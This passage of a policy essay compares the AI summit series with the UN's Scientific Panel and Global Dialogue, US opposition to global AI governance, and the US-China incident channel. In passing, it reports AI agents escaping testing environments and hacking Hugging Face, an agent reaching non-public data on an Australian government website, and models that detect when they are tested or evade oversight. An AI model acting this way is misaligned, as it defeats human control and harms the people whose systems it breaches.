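The promise to stop has since weakened. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 policies and for halting development in eight. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, with some citing what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms others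 can verify.

That condition gives some support to the case for small groups, because the companies are describing an agreement among a few states and firms. But the summits have brought those same states and firms together since 2023 without producing such an agreement.

The strongest defence of the commitments is that lawmakers took up the idea. Bengio said in May 2024 that the voluntary promises would need regulation behind them, Computer Weekly reported. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with providing a platform for the EU code, so the summits may have helped to start this process, although it took legislators in California and Europe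 to make the idea binding.

### Who follows up?

Critics of the summits reply that nothing agreed there was binding, that every host changed the focus and that no permanent staff checks what participants have done. Defenders of the summits largely agree. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed progress in July 2026, when hosts had been announced up to 2028, and found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy.

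The summits left no office to check the Seoul commitments, so non-profit groups did the counting described above, each with its own method. The 2025 proposal was for a small permanent team. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and officials would meet between summits to check on earlier promises. The promises would still not be binding, but a company that missed a deadline would have to explain itself to the governments that had set it.

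Part of the remedy Velasco and colleagues propose would make the fairness problem worse. They want to split the summits in two. A core group of leading AI states would deal with the governance of advanced AI, with the main companies as observers, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. They suggest 15 states and the EU for the core, chosen by criteria such as AI capability, expert talent and regulation. The list includes India, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American state. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, would have less of a role in frontier safety than they had then. The core states would also choose the hosts from among themselves.

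A separate core group would protect frontier safety, which dropped off the summit agenda as the guest list grew. But most of the world would have to accept safety decisions from a group it can't join, and governments first turned to the UN because they objected to this kind of exclusion.

### The American position

American unease about a UN role predates the Trump administration. The Washington think tank CEPA reported, after Guterres set up the Advisory Body, that the United States and its allies were worried about UN involvement. The Biden administration nevertheless endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and led the General Assembly's first AI resolution. The Trump administration eventually rejected a UN role, but in August 2025 it still let resolution 79/325, on the Panel and the Dialogue, pass without a vote.

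A month later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that no other country objected in this way. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation" and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

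The administration regards AI policy as a matter for sovereign states and thinks central control would slow the spread of a technology that brings growth. Competition with China underlies both views. The administration fears that China will use international bodies to shape the rules. It would rather set standards by exporting American chips, models and software, since if most countries build on American technology, they will follow American practice without a treaty.

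On 12 February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the Scientific Panel. Its delegate cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, but Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel and objected only to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Most American allies welcomed the appointments. The EU also spoke on behalf of Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea, among others, and Britain's delegate asked the Panel to publish its working methods.

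That leaves 72 of the 193 member states with no recorded vote. The UN's summary gives no reason. A state can lose its vote if it falls two years behind on its UN dues, and delegations sometimes miss meetings, so it would be wrong to count the 72 for either side. The vote shows that the United States was almost alone in opposing the Panel, though not that every state was eager to have it.

Eight days later, Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that policies built around safety and speculative risks protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy.

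Much of this criticism concerns powers that the UN doesn't have, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The administration can fairly reply that institutions gain powers over time. Guterres opened the Geneva meeting in July 2026 with a call for a global governance system, and a government that opposes such a system has some reason to object early.

Kratsios's claim about developing countries is weaker, because the Group of 77 supported the two bodies that he says hold these countries back. But many of their governments do care more about getting AI than restraining it. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026, 34 other nations joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI.

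The sovereignty argument appeals less to countries that import their AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply partnership, then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The administration is willing to control frontier AI when it makes the decision itself. That gives a foreign government that has built its services on American models a fairly good reason to want a forum where it has a say.

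### Why the American case also counts against the summits

The United States attacks the UN, but that doesn't make it an ally of the summits' supporters. Kratsios complained in New Delhi about "too many international forums", such as the Global Dialogue, and praised the summit series for replacing "Safety" with "Impact" in its name. CSIS found him sceptical of voluntary compacts too, and the early summits were trying to produce voluntary codes for frontier developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supports cooperation among like-minded countries but complains that too many such efforts have produced burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

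The United States still takes part in international work on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, remains in the measurement network and sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. None of these steps involved a request to restrain its companies. A core group that tried to set limits for frontier models would meet the same American objection as a UN agency, and it would have a harder time without the United States. The case for a small group depends on including the right states, and the United States is the most important of them.

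The administration has left some room for cooperation on particular harms. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said at the start of June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said officials were still discussing it and had not decided how to proceed.

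## Where the positions part, and what the record shows

### Does wider membership weaken the content?

Defenders of small groups expect governments to agree on less as more of them join. The summit texts seem to bear them out.

| Text | States endorsing | On severe risk | Dated work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | another summit in 2024 |
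| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | proposals for risk thresholds by the next summit (a hope, not a promise) |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | praise for the earlier summits' work | none |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | nothing | none |

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, the firmest deadline in the summit series. The Paris statement did not include the thresholds that the ministers had hoped for.

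The number of states is a poor explanation on its own, though. At Seoul, the 27 states in the ministers' group were more specific about severe risk than the ten in the leaders' session the day before. This shows that 27 governments, including Kenya, Indonesia and Chile, could agree on fairly precise language. It doesn't prove that bigger groups do better, because ministers usually go into more detail than leaders.

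Between Seoul and Paris the number of endorsing states doubled, but the host also changed, and France wanted to talk about jobs, access and market concentration. The United States probably had little influence on that agenda, because Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the summit and the French had been preparing for months. France's aims therefore likely explain most of the change in Paris. American preferences likely reinforced it in New Delhi, where the United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris one. India would probably have lost that endorsement if it had insisted on stronger wording, but only the drafts could show whether it tried.

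The first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, tested a larger group still. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

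- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

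None of the four areas of agreement mentions catastrophic risk, limits on frontier models or "red lines". Yet safe AI was among the meeting's planned themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, and IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks, reports that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. Of these, only capacity clearly reappears in the areas of agreement. Many civil society groups wanted more. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a separate meeting in Geneva pressed for red lines and for a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable.

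Child protection allows a rough comparison between a small group and a large one. At their June summit, the G7 countries committed to building safety into products from the start, to AI systems suited to the user's age, and to joint measures against AI-generated child abuse material, as Tanner and colleagues report. A month later, the co-chairs of the Dialogue in Geneva could record only that children's safety "must be considered". The G7's result was more concrete, but part of the difference comes from the Dialogue's mandate rather than the number of delegations, because the Dialogue was not trying to negotiate commitments.

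Joris de Mooij of New York University accepts much of the small-group argument. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), he writes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. The second Dialogue will be a fairer test of whether a large group can reach such agreement, because it has to seek "common understandings". The next summit will be another test, because Switzerland will host it while the same administration is in power in Washington. If many states signed a text there that named severe risks, it would be hard to keep arguing that having too many participants prevents agreement.

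### Who should assess the science?

Governments now have two scientific assessments of AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

| | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Scientific Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Origin | Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Experts | over 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Role of governments | 29 states nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | the Assembly appoints the members |
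| Scope | risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | opportunities and risks in seven domains, from health to culture |
| Policy advice | none | none |

The summit-commissioned report began with fewer contributors. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024) had 75. The UN Panel is smaller still, but its members come from more of the world. Eight are from Africa, and two are American, although the United States voted against the appointments.

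The two reports largely agree on frontier risks. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers and warns that models may detect when they are being tested. It adds that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Bengio's role in both projects may account for some of the overlap, so governments shouldn't treat the second report as fully independent confirmation of the first.

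The Panel adds most through its breadth. It found that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that 91% of notable models came from private firms. It also found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local patterns of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. A report about the most dangerous capabilities could easily overlook these safety problems.

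Some of the Panel's work is less careful. It repeats the figure of 118 countries that "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing the UN's trade and development body. The figure is almost certainly the Advisory Body's outdated count of signatures. The members also assume that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind, which is an odd premise for a scientific body with a non-political mandate because it takes a side in the dispute over where governance belongs.

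Governments disagreed over how much say they should have in the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Governments couldn't agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't settle how the Panel would set its working methods.

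The alternative was something closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to disown later. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which is far too slow for AI, where a six-year-old model is obsolete. Approval has also become more difficult as climate politics has worsened. The richer countries had the better argument on speed and independence, but the developing countries were right that governments may ignore findings they did not help produce.

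Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the Panel from the technology industry, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding industry altogether would shut out many people who know how frontier models work, but the presence of industry employees is still a weakness in a body whose report criticises safety testing for relying on developers' goodwill.

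Eryk Salvaggio objects instead to how the Panel defines AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions since 2019, when the OECD still referred to "human-defined objectives". The Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of the people who design them. Salvaggio fears that policies built on this wording will let developers escape responsibility. He is right about the definition, but less so about the report as a whole, where the Panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. He himself quotes a passage in which the members blame harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

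The Panel can move quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September the Panel had published a brief on the incident. Oweke notes that these faster briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

For now there is a reasonable case for keeping both the summit-commissioned report, which can go deeper on frontier systems, and the Panel, which can cover the effects that differ from country to country. The Panel's first full report, due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, will show whether it keeps to that division. If it mostly covers the same frontier risks under the same scientist, governments will have less reason to pay for both.

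### Can a universal forum matter if the United States rejects it?

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Only 15 of the UN's member states sit on the Council, and five of them, including the United States and China, can veto its resolutions. France called the meeting, arguing that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, as de Mooij reports in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

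The company heads who spoke wanted more international cooperation than their own government does. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for fast reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify compliance. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for licensing of frontier AI, although the panel he co-chairs is not allowed to make policy recommendations.

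The two leading AI powers disagreed in public. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia partly agreed with the United States. Its delegate also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any dialogue kept between governments and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

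In the same week, the United States was making an arrangement with China alone. On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later, both governments confirmed a deal.

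*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements of the published terms, which are very short. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the difference is less alarming than it looks.

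Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that a week later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is not clear that the channel is working yet.

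When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but his account does not amount to a treaty.

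This is decent evidence for the strictest form of the small-group case. An administration that rejects AI governance at the UN accepted an obligation of sorts towards the country that worries it most, and kept the subject narrow. No summit or UN meeting has persuaded it to accept as much.

But a channel between the United States and China does little for other governments. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that on the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public data. Under the arrangement as the two governments have described it, the United States would warn China, not Australia, about such an incident.

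The most obvious gap for a universal forum to fill is the lack of a wider reporting system, and work on one could begin without American permission. Governments could agree on what counts as an incident and share what they find in their own systems. Without the United States, they would still lack the records that best explain what went wrong, since American companies usually hold them. A universal forum can therefore matter to countries affected by AI even if the United States stays away, but it is unlikely to restrain American developers. The next serious incident will show how far the two-country channel reaches, including whether anyone informs the affected country.

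### Are the two tracks rivals?

Many of the same people and governments work on both tracks. Bengio is one example, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, is another. Five months after the Paris summit, she co-chaired a governance meeting for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. According to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), her co-chair was the head of the United Arab Emirates' digital regulator. The UAE has also offered to host a summit. France hosted the Paris summit and then brought frontier AI to the Security Council.

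Switzerland used the UN's Dialogue to announce the next summit, which suggests that it did not see the UN as a competitor. Its minister Albert Rösti gave the dates in Geneva in July 2026, in a speech on behalf of about 40 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He said Switzerland wanted the summit to address how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI.

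The summits and the UN process do compete for time and money. The second Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the summit is in Geneva seven weeks later, on 21 and 22 June. That leaves little time for a small foreign ministry that may have one or two people working on AI. The 2026 Dialogue at least took place in the same city and week as other UN technology meetings. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland expects to spend nearly six million francs on its summit. The UN, by contrast, has to run the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources and donations.

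The overlap in subject matter is a bigger problem than scheduling. When the summits dealt with frontier safety and the UN with development, governments had a clear reason to attend both. Since New Delhi, the summits have covered many of the same subjects as the Dialogue, with a similarly wide membership and non-binding texts. The Swiss have chosen innovation and trustworthy AI as their priorities, under the vague motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

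The order of the meetings gives the Swiss an opportunity. By June the Panel will have published its full report, and the Dialogue's co-chairs will have tried to find common understandings among governments. The Swiss could build on the New York results and ask the companies for commitments with deadlines, as South Korea and Britain did in 2024. If they write another general declaration instead, ministers will be repeating the discussion they had in May.
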